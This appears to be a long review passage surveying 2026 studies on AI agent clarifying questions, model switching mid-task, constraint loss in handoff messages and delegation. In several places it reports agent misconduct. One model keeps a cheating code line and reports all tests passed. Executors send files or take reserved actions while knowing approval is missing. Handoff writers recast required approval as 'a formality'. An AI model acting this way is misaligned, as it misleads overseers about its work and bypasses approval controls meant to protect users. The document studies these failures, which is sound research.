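There are two more reasons for some caution. Anyone can download 200 of the 300 tasks, so some companies may have trained their models on them. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Three of the six highest-ranked models are Meta's. However, Meta's lead over Anthropic is within the margin of error, and Grok 4.7, from xAI, scored 76.00, so the overall improvement doesn't depend on Meta's results.

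### Real jobs, and questions people can answer

Missing information still lowers recent models' scores considerably in a test based on paid work. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client without limit, but must then build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, passing 67 tasks. The researchers also gave two of the cheaper models the same tasks under different conditions.

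| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| The request and the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

By asking questions, the agents recovered a little more than half of what they had lost because of the missing requirements, even though they were instructed to clarify anything critical. Misunderstood answers seem to have been a smaller problem. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the nine models later described it wrongly only 3% to 6% of the time.

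The simulated client knows all its requirements from the start, which real clients don't. In the original Upwork conversations, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged only after the first quarter of the conversation. An agent that has to ask all its questions before starting work couldn't ask about a requirement the client hasn't thought of yet.

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from bug reports and had one model write questions before a separate coding agent began the repair. Without questions, the agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs, and with the full report it fixed 41.6%. Questions from GPT-5, about five per report, raised the rate to 35.6%. A model with only 8 billion parameters, which the researchers trained to write the questions, reached 36.8% with three per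 report. That is a difference of three bugs across 250 reports, so the smaller model's main advantage is that the user has fewer questions to answer.

The training rewarded questions that were new, specific to the report, likely to matter and possible for the user to answer. A user can paste in an error message but usually doesn't know the order in which the program's internal components run. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. They think the useless exchanges cluttered the coding agent's context. In one case, GPT-5 wrote only unanswerable questions, while the trained model wrote none. Still, only about 37% of the trained model's questions had an answer in the full report.

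### Gaps that don't matter and people who don't answer

All the information missing from HiL-Bench tasks is essential. The annotators rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection. Real requests leave out many such details, and a good agent picks a sensible value, mentions it and carries on. HiL-Bench can't show whether an agent would do this or stop to ask.

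*From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested this more directly with 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts. Some of the missing facts would change the best plan, and others sounded similar but made no difference. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so they were not much good at telling which missing facts they needed.

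The instructions in HiL-Bench also tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve. Arrangements like these can make a large difference, as Codex's rise from 7% to 53% shows. An agent whose instructions never mention asking may do much worse than its leaderboard position suggests.

The simulated human also costs nothing to ask, replies at once and is always right. Under the earlier formula for a supervisor who may not reply, an agent whose only goal is to pass should therefore ask whenever it has any doubt. Only the precision part of Ask-F1 discourages unnecessary questions. A workplace with one supervisor and a long queue would need an agent that asks much less readily.

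Real people are also less helpful than simulated ones. Zhou recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people worked with an agent, and compared them with sessions in which a model played the user. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, the simulated user failed to mention the fact that would have corrected it in 7% of cases, compared with 43% for real people. An agent that treats a lack of objection to its plan as agreement will therefore often go ahead with a bad plan. It would do better to ask about the particular facts the plan depends on.

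## Experiments on switching models in the middle of a task

When an agent hands off a half-finished task, rather than asking a question and continuing the work itself, the receiver takes on the edited files, the test results and a long record of the sender's reasoning, some of it probably wrong. Several coding products let users switch models in the middle of a task, often to replace a struggling cheap model with a stronger one. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such switches.

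The Amazon Web Services researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, with tests that check each repair. They paired a cheap model with a strong one from the same family, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. One model started the task and the other took over at one of seven preset points. The researchers tested switches in both directions, for a total of 58,000 runs. By the earliest point, about 5% of the starting model's runs had ended, and by the latest, about half had. On tasks of medium difficulty, Haiku handed over after 35 to 66 steps and Luna, which works in fewer steps, after 8 to 11.

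### Four ways to pass on the work

Ganz and colleagues varied what information the receiver had about the earlier work, but it always worked on the files as the sender had left them. With the full trajectory, the receiver read everything the sender had written, done and seen, but was not told that the model had changed. With a sender's summary, it read only an account the sender had written. With a receiver's summary, it read the trajectory once, wrote its own account and then worked from that alone. With files only, it got the original task and a note that a previous agent had worked on it and that any changes were still in place.

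To compare these methods, the researchers calculated how much of the quality gap between the two models each one recovered:

> recovery = (pass rate with the switch − cheap model's pass rate) / (strong model's pass rate − cheap model's pass rate)

A recovery of 0% means the switch did no better than the cheap model alone, and 100% means it did as well as the strong model alone. For example, Luna alone solved 58.7% of the tasks and Sol alone solved 83.7%. When Luna started and Sol took over with files only, they solved 79.7%. Recovery was therefore (79.7 − 58.7) / (83.7 − 58.7) = 21/25, or 84%. (The published recoveries are averages over the seven switch points, so they can differ by a point or so from what the average pass rates give.)

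### Calling in the strong model

| | Claude: solved | Cost per task | Recovery | GPT: solved | Cost per task | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 0% | 58.7% | $0.06 | 0% |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 100% | 83.7% | $0.47 | 100% |
| Switch with full trajectory | 69.2% | $1.61 | 47% | 67.5% | $0.36 | 36% |
| Switch with sender's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 60% | 68.8% | $0.27 | 40% |
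| Switch with receiver's summary | 69.6% | $0.98 | 49% | 68.8% | $0.43 | 40% |
| Switch with files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 64% | 79.7% | $0.50 | 84% |
| Abandon and restart | 79.2% | $0.90 | 100% | 83.7% | $0.51 | 100% |

Passing on the full trajectory, the default way to switch, recovered less than half of the gap in both model families. With the Claude models, it also cost more than twice as much as using Opus from the start. A model rereads its whole context at every step, so each Opus step included the cost of processing about 47 steps of Haiku's work. On average, an Opus step cost 2.2 times as much as when Opus started from the sender's summary. Switching from Luna to Sol was cheaper than using Sol throughout, because Luna had taken only about ten steps by the switch and costs about an eighth as much per task as Sol. However, switching solved 16 fewer tasks in every hundred than using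 Sol throughout.

Files only was the most accurate way to switch, but the results in the table favor starting again. The last row is calculated by adding the cost of the cheap model's abandoned work to the cost of an ordinary run by the strong model. With the GPT models, restarting costs one cent more per task than passing on the files and solves four more tasks per hundred. With Claude, it costs nine cents more and solves nearly seven more. An operator should usually discard the cheap model's work and restart, unless some of it has already taken effect.

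These figures don't show that operators should always start with the strong model. They leave out tasks finished before the switch point, where starting with the cheap model saves the most money. Haiku alone would also have solved 60.7% of the tasks they include, so a system that escalated only the rest would get more benefit per dollar.

Hard tasks may be an exception for the Claude models. On problems rated as more than an hour's work, passing on either kind of summary or only the files cost less than using Opus throughout and recovered 65% to 74% of the gap. Passing on the full trajectory recovered 47% and still cost more than using Opus alone. Ganz and colleagues call this result exploratory because each comparison covered only about 24 tasks.

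### Handing the rest to a cheaper model

Switching in the other direction, from the strong model to the cheap one, reversed the ranking. When Opus started and Haiku finished, passing on the full trajectory recovered 50% of the gap between the two models, while passing on only the files recovered 28%. With the GPT models, Sol and Luna, the figures were 79% and 53%. A user might switch this way once the difficult reasoning seems to be over, and with Claude it worked fairly well. Haiku alone solved 54.6% of these tasks at $0.41 each. When it continued from Opus's trajectory, the pass rate was 65.6% at $0.51, compared with 75.8% at $0.85 for Opus alone. Switching from Sol to Luna kept more of the stronger model's quality but saved only six of the 47 cents that Sol alone cost per task.

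The cheap models seem to have repeated work when they didn't receive the trajectory. Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps with only the files as with a summary by Opus, and Luna took twice as many with only the files as with a summary by Sol.

The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. In both model families and both directions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in pass rates between handing over only the files and handing over the full trajectory excludes zero. But the benefit of dropping the trajectory when escalating was much smaller for Claude (3.1 percentage points) than for GPT (12.2).

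Other studies disagree on how well a model can use another's reasoning. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that models could often build on another model's incomplete reasoning. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, gave models the beginning of a stronger model's correct solution to mathematics problems that they could hardly ever solve alone. No model then solved more than 9.2% of the problems common to all the models. Haiku was in a much easier position because it could solve more than half of its tasks without help. A coding trajectory also contains facts, such as which file holds the bug, that a model can use even if it couldn't have worked them out itself.

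### Does the receiver inherit the sender's mistakes?

Ganz and colleagues suggest that a strong model may be "anchored" by the cheap model's mistakes. If Luna has spent ten steps on a mistaken theory of the bug, Sol may pursue that theory even though it would never have produced it alone.

The GPT results fit this explanation well. If the length of the trajectory were the main problem, a short summary should have solved most of it, but both kinds of summary recovered 40% of the gap, hardly more than the full trajectory. Passing on only the files recovered 84%. The step counts also support this explanation. Sol takes about 17 steps to do a task alone, and it took about 15 after receiving only the files but about seven after receiving the full trajectory, which suggests that it accepted Luna's findings without investigating for itself.

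The case is weaker for Claude. Opus took about 27 steps whether it received the full trajectory or only the files, and it did about as well with a summary by Haiku as with only the files. The length of Haiku's trajectory may therefore explain as much as its mistakes do. Warning Opus that a different model had done the earlier work also made little difference, raising the pass rate from 69.3% to 70.5%.

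Experiments that planted mistakes provide more direct evidence. Li and Goyal interrupted models on problems they had solved before and inserted a passage of reasoning about a different question. On average, the models still solved 74.9% of the mathematics problems and 59.1% of the coding problems. Skill at mathematics did not guarantee recovery, since the model with the highest scores recovered only 33.4% of the time and a much smaller one recovered 98.4% of the time. These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and an irrelevant passage is easier to recognize than a plausible mistake. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than three quarters of models' wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the context. Models also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, even wrong ones, so a receiver that inherits a mistake may be less likely to escalate again.

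A receiver can also recognize a mistake and leave it in place. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models sessions in which a weaker model had already cheated or written a false record. Five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, handled 81% of these sessions properly, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code. In many cases the model had pointed out the cheat. In one task, the weaker model had added a line that returned a wrong answer so that the code would pass a faulty test. Opus called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all the tests passed, while Astra deleted the line.

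Passing on only the files wouldn't solve this problem, because the cheat is in the files. Showing the receiver exactly what the sender had changed reduced the number of runs in which an edited test survived from 17 of 18 to 1 of 18. Code written to satisfy a faulty test still survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22.

### Taking over an interrupted task

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, seem at first to contradict Ganz and colleagues. They interrupted an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 75 tasks from the same benchmark and had another agent take over. The interruptions came after the first edit to the code, the first test result, or the first edit that followed a failed test. This gave 181 starting points, and in 61 of them the code was already correct, so the second agent only had to avoid breaking it.

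The receiver got the files alone, the files with the full trajectory, or the files with notes. The notes were either an ordinary summary or a set of fixed fields for the files changed, the test evidence, what was still uncertain and what the receiver might need to undo.

| Receiver | Solved with files only | With full trajectory | With summary | With structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
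| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

Here, passing on the full trajectory worked best and passing on only the files worked worst. The trajectory and the notes also cut the typical number of actions and tool results after the handoff by 20% to 59%. KC and Budathoki call the work of rediscovering what the sender already knew "handoff debt". It was largest after a failed test, when the files alone can't show what the sender tried or why it changed the code. At those points, the best record raised Devstral's success rate by 19.4 percentage points.

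The two studies are easier to reconcile if the effect of a trajectory depends on how capable the receiver is compared with the sender. All three of KC and Budathoki's receivers were open models of roughly the sender's size, so their handoffs resemble Opus passing work to Haiku more than the reverse. Devstral, the weakest receiver when given only the files, gained the most from the trajectory. The instructions also differed. KC and Budathoki told receivers to treat the record as historical evidence and to check the code before relying on it, while Ganz and colleagues added only a message telling Opus that another model had done the work. An instruction to check might make a trajectory safer for a strong receiver too, but neither study tested this.

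### When to switch, and when to start again

Waiting made escalation less effective. With the full trajectory, Claude's recovery rate fell from 57% at the three earliest switch points to 39% at the four latest, and GPT's fell from 44% to 30%. This is a reason to escalate early, although in theory there is also value in waiting for better evidence.

All of these switches came at preset points, whereas an agent would normally escalate because something had gone wrong. It isn't clear how this would change the results. A stuck agent probably has more mistakes in its trajectory, which could make anchoring worse. But KC and Budathoki found records most useful just after a failure.

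In *TACIT-Switch*, Lei and Huang (2026) tested a program that permanently hands a task from a cheap model to a stronger one when the cheap model shows signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or stalled progress. In one household task in a text-based game, the cheap model had to put a clean ladle on a table, but it kept picking the ladle up and putting it down without washing it. The stronger model took over after the ninth action and finished in six more. This method solved 159 of 274 tasks, while switching after a fixed 16 actions solved 137 at almost the same cost.

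The exact step at which the switch happened mattered less. In 34 failed attempts, the strong model took over at the step another model had recommended in hindsight, and it finished 21 tasks. It finished 23 when it took over three steps earlier and 18 when it took over three steps later. An operator may therefore need only a rough signal of when to switch, provided it doesn't come late.

Signs of trouble show that the cheap model may fail, but not whether the stronger model would succeed. In Shaikh's coding test, the stronger model often failed on the same problems. *LEASH* (2026), which describes a similar system for agents that operate a computer, acknowledges that these signs have this limitation.

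*SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) has a cheap model work on a coding task for up to four turns. A small trained model then reads the trajectory and predicts whether the cheap model will succeed. If success seems unlikely, a strong model starts again from the original request, without the cheap model's trajectory. The researchers chose a restart partly because earlier work had found that a strong model tends to repeat a weak one's mistakes after reading its reasoning.

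The few wasted turns cost little in this setup because a complete attempt by the cheap model, GPT-5 mini, cost about three cents, compared with 78 cents for the strong model, Gemini 3 Pro. Haiku cost more than half as much per task as Opus, so an operator using that pair would save much less by starting with the cheaper model.

Son and colleagues scored routers on a scale where 1 means matching the strong model's success rate at the cheap model's cost. On 100 SWE-bench tasks with GPT-5 mini as the cheap model, their router scored 0.69 to 0.71, depending on how many turns it read. The best router that saw only the request scored 0.57. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model, reading the trajectory raised the best score from 0.63 to between 0.72 and 0.78.

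The evidence for the method is still thin. On a second set of tasks, from software projects outside the training data, giving the router GPT-5 mini's trajectory lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.55 or less. Son and colleagues prove that extra information can't hurt an ideal router, but a trained one can misread it. Even on the SWE-bench tasks, the trajectory hardly improved the router's ability to tell the cheap model's successes from its failures, so the better scores there are hard to explain.

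### Choosing a model before work begins

A router that picks the right model at the start avoids the need to switch. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers that choose among 13 leading models of the time. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. These figures come from each router's best setting, chosen using the test results, so an operator should expect somewhat smaller gains.

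Several routers were no better than sending everything to GPT-5. It was hard to save money with FrugalGPT, a well-known cascade, without losing accuracy. The commercial service OpenRouter, which chose from its own list of models, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5. *LLMRouter* (2026) reports that trained routers did beat the largest model, because smaller models solved many of the requests it failed. But the best router depended on how much weight the operator gave to cost.

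Routers often choose badly because they know too little about the models. In *Agent-as-a-Router*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 assign 2,919 coding tasks to eight models. The chosen models scored 41.4% on average, less than the 47.5% from a simple rule that used the best model for each category of task. When the researchers gave Sonnet each model's past results by category, its choices scored 47.7%. A perfect choice for every task would have scored 57.0%, but a real router can't fully reach that figure because it includes lucky attempts.

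### What to pass on outside coding

Ganz and colleagues compared the four ways of passing on work only on coding tasks, where the receiver can find many of the facts by reading the files. They also tested passing on the full trajectory in two other kinds of task, where escalation recovered much more of the gap than in coding.

In 535 conversations, a simulated user revealed the requirements one message at a time. Switching from Haiku to Opus closed 86% of the performance gap between the two models and cost less than using Opus throughout. No model could solve these tasks until the last requirement arrived, and by then Opus had taken over. On difficult web research questions, switching from Luna to Sol closed about 96% of the gap, but it cost more than abandoning Luna's search and starting again with Sol.

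An escalation policy should therefore specify when to switch and what to pass on, as well as who receives the task. On the same coding tasks, Sol succeeded 67.5% of the time with Luna's full trajectory and 79.7% with only the files. The simple formula for handing off doesn't account for this difference, because it treats the receiver's chance of being right, q, as a property of the receiver and the case. An operator who measures q with one kind of handoff can't assume it will hold for another.

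The shop's support agent could send a stronger model the customer's messages, the courier's record and the policy, but leave out its own view of which rule should take precedence. This would keep the facts and reduce the risk of the stronger model anchoring on that view, although none of these studies tested that combination. Dropping the whole conversation would be a mistake, because it would remove the customer's remark about her bank, which appears nowhere else, and any approval or refusal the supervisor had already given.

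## Experiments on what is lost in the handoff message

An agent that takes over a coding task can check much of what it is told against the files, but it usually can't check for a missing approval this way. If the handoff message doesn't make clear that the agent must wait for approval, it may have no other way to find out. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested what happens when one agent finds such a condition and another has to act on it in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026).

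In one example, a company has to send out a summary about a vendor before a deadline. The agent that reviews the request correctly finds that sharing the file outside the company requires a security review, and that nobody has approved it. The writer of the handoff message then calls the approval "a formality that will be completed after" and adds that it should not block the deadline. The executor, the agent that acts on the message, acknowledges that approval is still missing and sends the file anyway (the action is simulated).

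### Mentioning a condition and preserving its force

A message preserves a stop condition only if an agent acting on it would still wait until someone has met the condition. A check that only looked for the topic would miss the loss in this example, because the missing approval appears at every stage. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this loss "constraint drift", in which a constraint may still be in the text but no longer controls what the agent does.

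Sun and colleagues divide a stop condition into four parts. For the coffee machine refund, they would be:

| Part | What the receiver learns | The $240 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Stop label | The action is forbidden for now | Do not pay yet |
| Prerequisite | What has to happen first | Approval of a refund over $100 |
| Responsible authority | Who can settle it | The supervisor |
| Fallback | What the receiver may do instead | Send her the request and tell the customer to expect a delay |

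Suppose the support agent writes to the billing agent, "This is over my usual limit, so it may be worth running it past the supervisor at some point." The message mentions the limit and the supervisor, but the billing agent could read it and pay immediately.

### Which messages weakened the condition

The main experiment had 1,296 episodes and six model configurations (five models, one of which ran both with and without extended reasoning). The tasks included exporting customer data and changing audit logs. The reviewer identified the stop condition correctly in every episode, so any failure happened after that step. The executor chose from a fixed list of actions and could not see the full policy or the approval record. Its instructions were to treat the message as authoritative, to stop for an explicit condition and not to stop for a mere caveat.

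Sun and colleagues then varied how the message came to be written.

| How the condition reached the executor | Messages that weakened it | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Approval left for a later agent to sort out ("ownership deferral") | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression that kept a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Condition fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
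| Repeated assurances that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| A similar past case offered as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Repeated compression weakened the condition most often but led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral. This may be because ownership deferral can make the approval look settled, which gives the executor a reason to go ahead, while compression mostly removes details.

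The models also differed greatly. Across all message types, DeepSeek V4 Pro took a forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes with extended reasoning and 43.1% without it. GPT-5.4 mini never did, although 22.7% of its messages weakened the condition.

These figures don't estimate how often handoffs fail in ordinary use, because the tasks were synthetic and the researchers chose kinds of message they expected to weaken the condition. In the repeated compression test, a model simulated the whole chain of summaries in a single response. The executor also had instructions to trust the message, whereas many real agents could look up the approval themselves.

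### Repairing the message or checking before acting

Sun and colleagues next took 64 messages, nearly all of which had weakened the condition, and gave each one to two executors. With the messages unchanged, the executors took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. When the researchers inserted all four parts of the condition, that rate fell to 0%, and the executors recognized the condition in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%.

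A related test used newly written messages and restored one missing part at a time. Without any repair, executors took the forbidden action 81.2% of the time. Restoring only the prerequisite, which told the executor which approval was missing, reduced this only to 73.4%. Restoring only the responsible authority reduced it to 21.9%, only the fallback to 10.9%, and only the stop label to 0%. The stop label's result is partly due to the executor's instructions, which told it to stop for an explicit condition. In real use, an agent would still need the other parts, because a stop label alone doesn't tell it whom to ask.

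The researchers also left the 64 messages unchanged and told the executor to check for authorization before acting. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, and stricter checks reduced them to 0%, but 95.3% of the messages still had a weakened condition.

An operator who looked only at the final actions would miss the problems in these handoffs. Suppose the shop's payment software blocks the $240 refund because it is over the cap, but the case record still contains a message that describes the supervisor's approval as a formality. The next morning, another agent reads that message and tells the customer that her refund is on its way. The software can't catch this mistake because the agent makes no payment. The shop should keep the check on payments, but it also needs to compare handoff messages with the original request and policy.

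### When nobody tries to weaken the condition

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary delegation, without any messages designed to weaken a condition. It used 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some work and reserves certain actions for later approval. In one, the agents must check vendor payments and prepare a batch, but must not issue or post anything until the user approves. The software gives them the tools to do the reserved actions as well as the requested work.

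On average across five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and networks of equal agents did so in 0.7%. In hierarchies, where supervisors divide the work and pass it down, the rate was 11.7%. It rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. Hierarchies also completed 97.1% of the tasks, compared with about 86% for the other arrangements, so an operator who gave them up to avoid the problem would complete fewer tasks.

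More than 70% of the lost constraints disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five models, weakened or dropped the constraint in 44.7% of runs, more than any other model. All-Sol hierarchies still took a reserved action in only 1.0% of tasks, apparently because the Sol agents at the bottom were cautious. When Sol led and the much cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano carried out the work, the rate was 24.9%. All-Nano hierarchies averaged about 9%, so the mixed team did worse than a team of either model, which an operator who tested the two models separately would not have expected.

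Lost constraints don't explain all of these violations. In three-level hierarchies, Qwen3.7 Plus agents took a reserved action in 33.5% of tasks, but the model that judged the messages found a weakened or missing constraint in only 1.3%. That judge caught 83% of the losses that human raters identified in a sample, so it probably didn't miss enough to explain the difference. In many of these runs, the executor seems to have received the constraint and taken the reserved action anyway.

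Xu and colleagues compared two remedies. The first checks every tool call against a policy derived from the user's original request. It reduced unauthorized actions in every model configuration and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The second passes the policy down the chain and lets each agent narrow it but not widen it. This eliminated unauthorized actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required, because agents removed permissions that later agents needed. The result is a reason for caution about Tomašev and colleagues' proposal that each handoff should carry less authority than the one before. The principle may be sound, but agents are poor at judging how much authority to pass on.

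Exact details can also disappear. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator interviewed a simulated business user and sent written instructions to a coding subagent. The exact names of the program's input and output fields went missing in about 10% of attempts. The strongest models didn't have this problem, but for weaker ones a single wrong name can make an otherwise good program unusable.

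### Short summaries keep the facts and lose the rules

When an agent has to write a very short message, it tends to keep the facts and drop the restrictions on their use. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 scenarios in which agents coordinate work such as scheduling. Each scenario mixes facts that the next agent needs with sensitive facts and rules about them, such as that a detail is for the scheduler only. The researchers scored how well each kind of content survived, where 1 means all of it survived intact. Under a 25-word limit, the needed facts scored at least 0.97 with every model, while the rules scored between 0.53 and 0.69. Under a 40-word limit, GPT-5-mini still scored 0.92 on the rules, so the extreme limit caused much of the loss.

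The wording of a rule mattered as much as its presence. When GPT-5-mini was the next agent and received a sensitive fact with no rule, it disclosed the fact in 44 of 48 outputs. Adding "use discretion" reduced this only to 35, while stating explicitly that the fact was confidential reduced it to two. In chains of three handoffs, later agents sometimes dropped the sensitive fact along with its rule, so they disclosed less even though the rule had been lost.

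An agent can lose a condition in the same way when it summarizes for itself. As a long session approaches the context limit, software often replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. When the user asked it to continue after compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

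In broader tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Those tests inserted the instructions into long conversations about other things, which probably made them easier to overlook. Even so, summaries of real coding sessions kept at most 28.6%. When separate software extracted the instructions and attached them to the summary, more than 90% survived.

Listing requirements separately helps only if the list is complete. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes accidental loss from tampering. A digital signature can reveal that someone altered the list after it was signed, but not that a requirement was already missing.

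### One lost fact can cause either error

Information lost in a handoff can make the next agent escalate too little or too much. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) had agents carry out a bank's checks on customers and write their own handoffs. In one kind of case, an agent learns that a company has a hidden owner. If its report omits the owner, the deciding agent doesn't screen that person and fails to escalate. In another, a customer has the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public position requires extra checks, but the date of birth and nationality show that they are different people. If the report omits this, the deciding agent escalates a case it could have closed.

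Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, lost 22 of 26 relevant facts that had to cross two handoffs in a system with an orchestrator and subagents. In a fixed sequence of three agents, it lost nine of 16. GPT-4.1 mini lost one of 18 in the first system and one of 30 in the second. A single agent lost none because it had no handoffs. The numbers are small, and the agents handled only eight of 596 cases correctly from start to finish, so the experiment shows how both errors can arise but not how common they would be in a competent system. It also suggests that when the deciding agent has incomplete information, telling it to escalate more or less readily would be the wrong remedy.

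### Summaries of summaries

A chain of agents can lose information even if every agent writes a reasonable note. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured this with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. It compared a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one round each and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. All six models did worse in the chain. After eight agents, the chain performed as well as a single agent did after two and a half to four rounds.

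To find the cause, Liu added two arrangements. In one, agents still passed on only a 300-character note, but the writer could read the record of every earlier round. In the other, the next agent received the whole record and no note. Let M be the score of the single agent, F the score with the full record, C the score with notes written from that record, and R the score with notes written from the previous note and one round of play. The total loss then splits into three parts:

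> M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

M − F is the loss from changing agents, F − C the loss from compressing the record once, and C − R the loss from writing each summary from the previous one. For GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where it lost the most, the scores out of five were M = 4.24, F = 4.29, C = 3.47 and R = 1.65. Changing agents did not lower the score, compressing once lowered it by 0.82, and repeated summarizing lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss. Repeated summarizing accounted for 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra but 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Choosing the games with the largest losses probably exaggerates the effect. Across all 56 games, writing each summary from the full record instead of the previous summary recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that Sol lost.

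Liu's explanation is that a player can notice some rules only by comparing several rounds. An agent that has seen one round leaves out observations whose importance it can't yet recognize, and the next agent can't recover them from the note. Asking for evidence or a more structured note hardly helped, but allowing notes of up to 1,500 characters did help, because the writer could include observations as well as conclusions.

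These were artificial games, and a refund request has fewer hidden rules to discover. Still, if the customer's case passes through several agents, each should write its summary from her messages and the shop's records rather than from the previous summary, which may leave out her remark about the bank because nobody had yet realized it mattered.

### Facts that only one agent knows

An agent may also leave out a fact because it doesn't realize the others lack it. Psychologists test this in human groups with "hidden profile" tasks. In these tasks, the facts everyone knows favor the wrong choice, and the right one becomes clear only when members share what only they know.

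*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the other two destinations look better. One agent also knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two agents each know half of the reason to avoid the tunnel to East Town. If the agents put these facts together, they will choose North Hill, which people can still reach by road.

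Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, human participants were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. The agents could use a fact once another agent had shared it, but they seldom got the others to share what they knew. Giving the discussion a simple structure improved their results considerably.

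Some newer models still had this problem. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 discussions with each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents, the most capable tested, chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Most of the groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because the facts they shared pointed to the wrong option.

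Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter might help here, but it could make them easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent relied on reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied, and several models trusted the liar too much. An agent therefore needs to be willing to listen when another agent reports a surprising fact, and also needs some way to check it, such as looking at the payment ledger.

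## Experiments on delegating to other agents

Any message between agents can lose something, so delegating part of a task has to bring a benefit that outweighs this risk as well as the extra cost. If the agent could have done the work as well or better itself, handing it over is over-delegation. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, express the trade-off as a quantity for the orchestrator to maximize:

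> probability of success − λ × cost

Here λ converts cost into an equivalent loss of probability. Suppose a good market report is worth $100 to the shop, so each dollar of cost counts as much as one percentage point of success. If subagents add $4 to the cost, they are worth using only if they raise the chance of a good report by more than four percentage points.

### The case for delegating

Subagents keep their reading out of the orchestrator's context. They can also work in parallel, and each can have a short list of tools suited to its job. Anthropic reports that an agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to pick the right one.

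Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 post about Claude's Research feature, reports that an orchestrator running Claude Opus 4, with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, scored 90.2% higher on an internal research test than Opus 4 working alone. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The orchestrator divided the task among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

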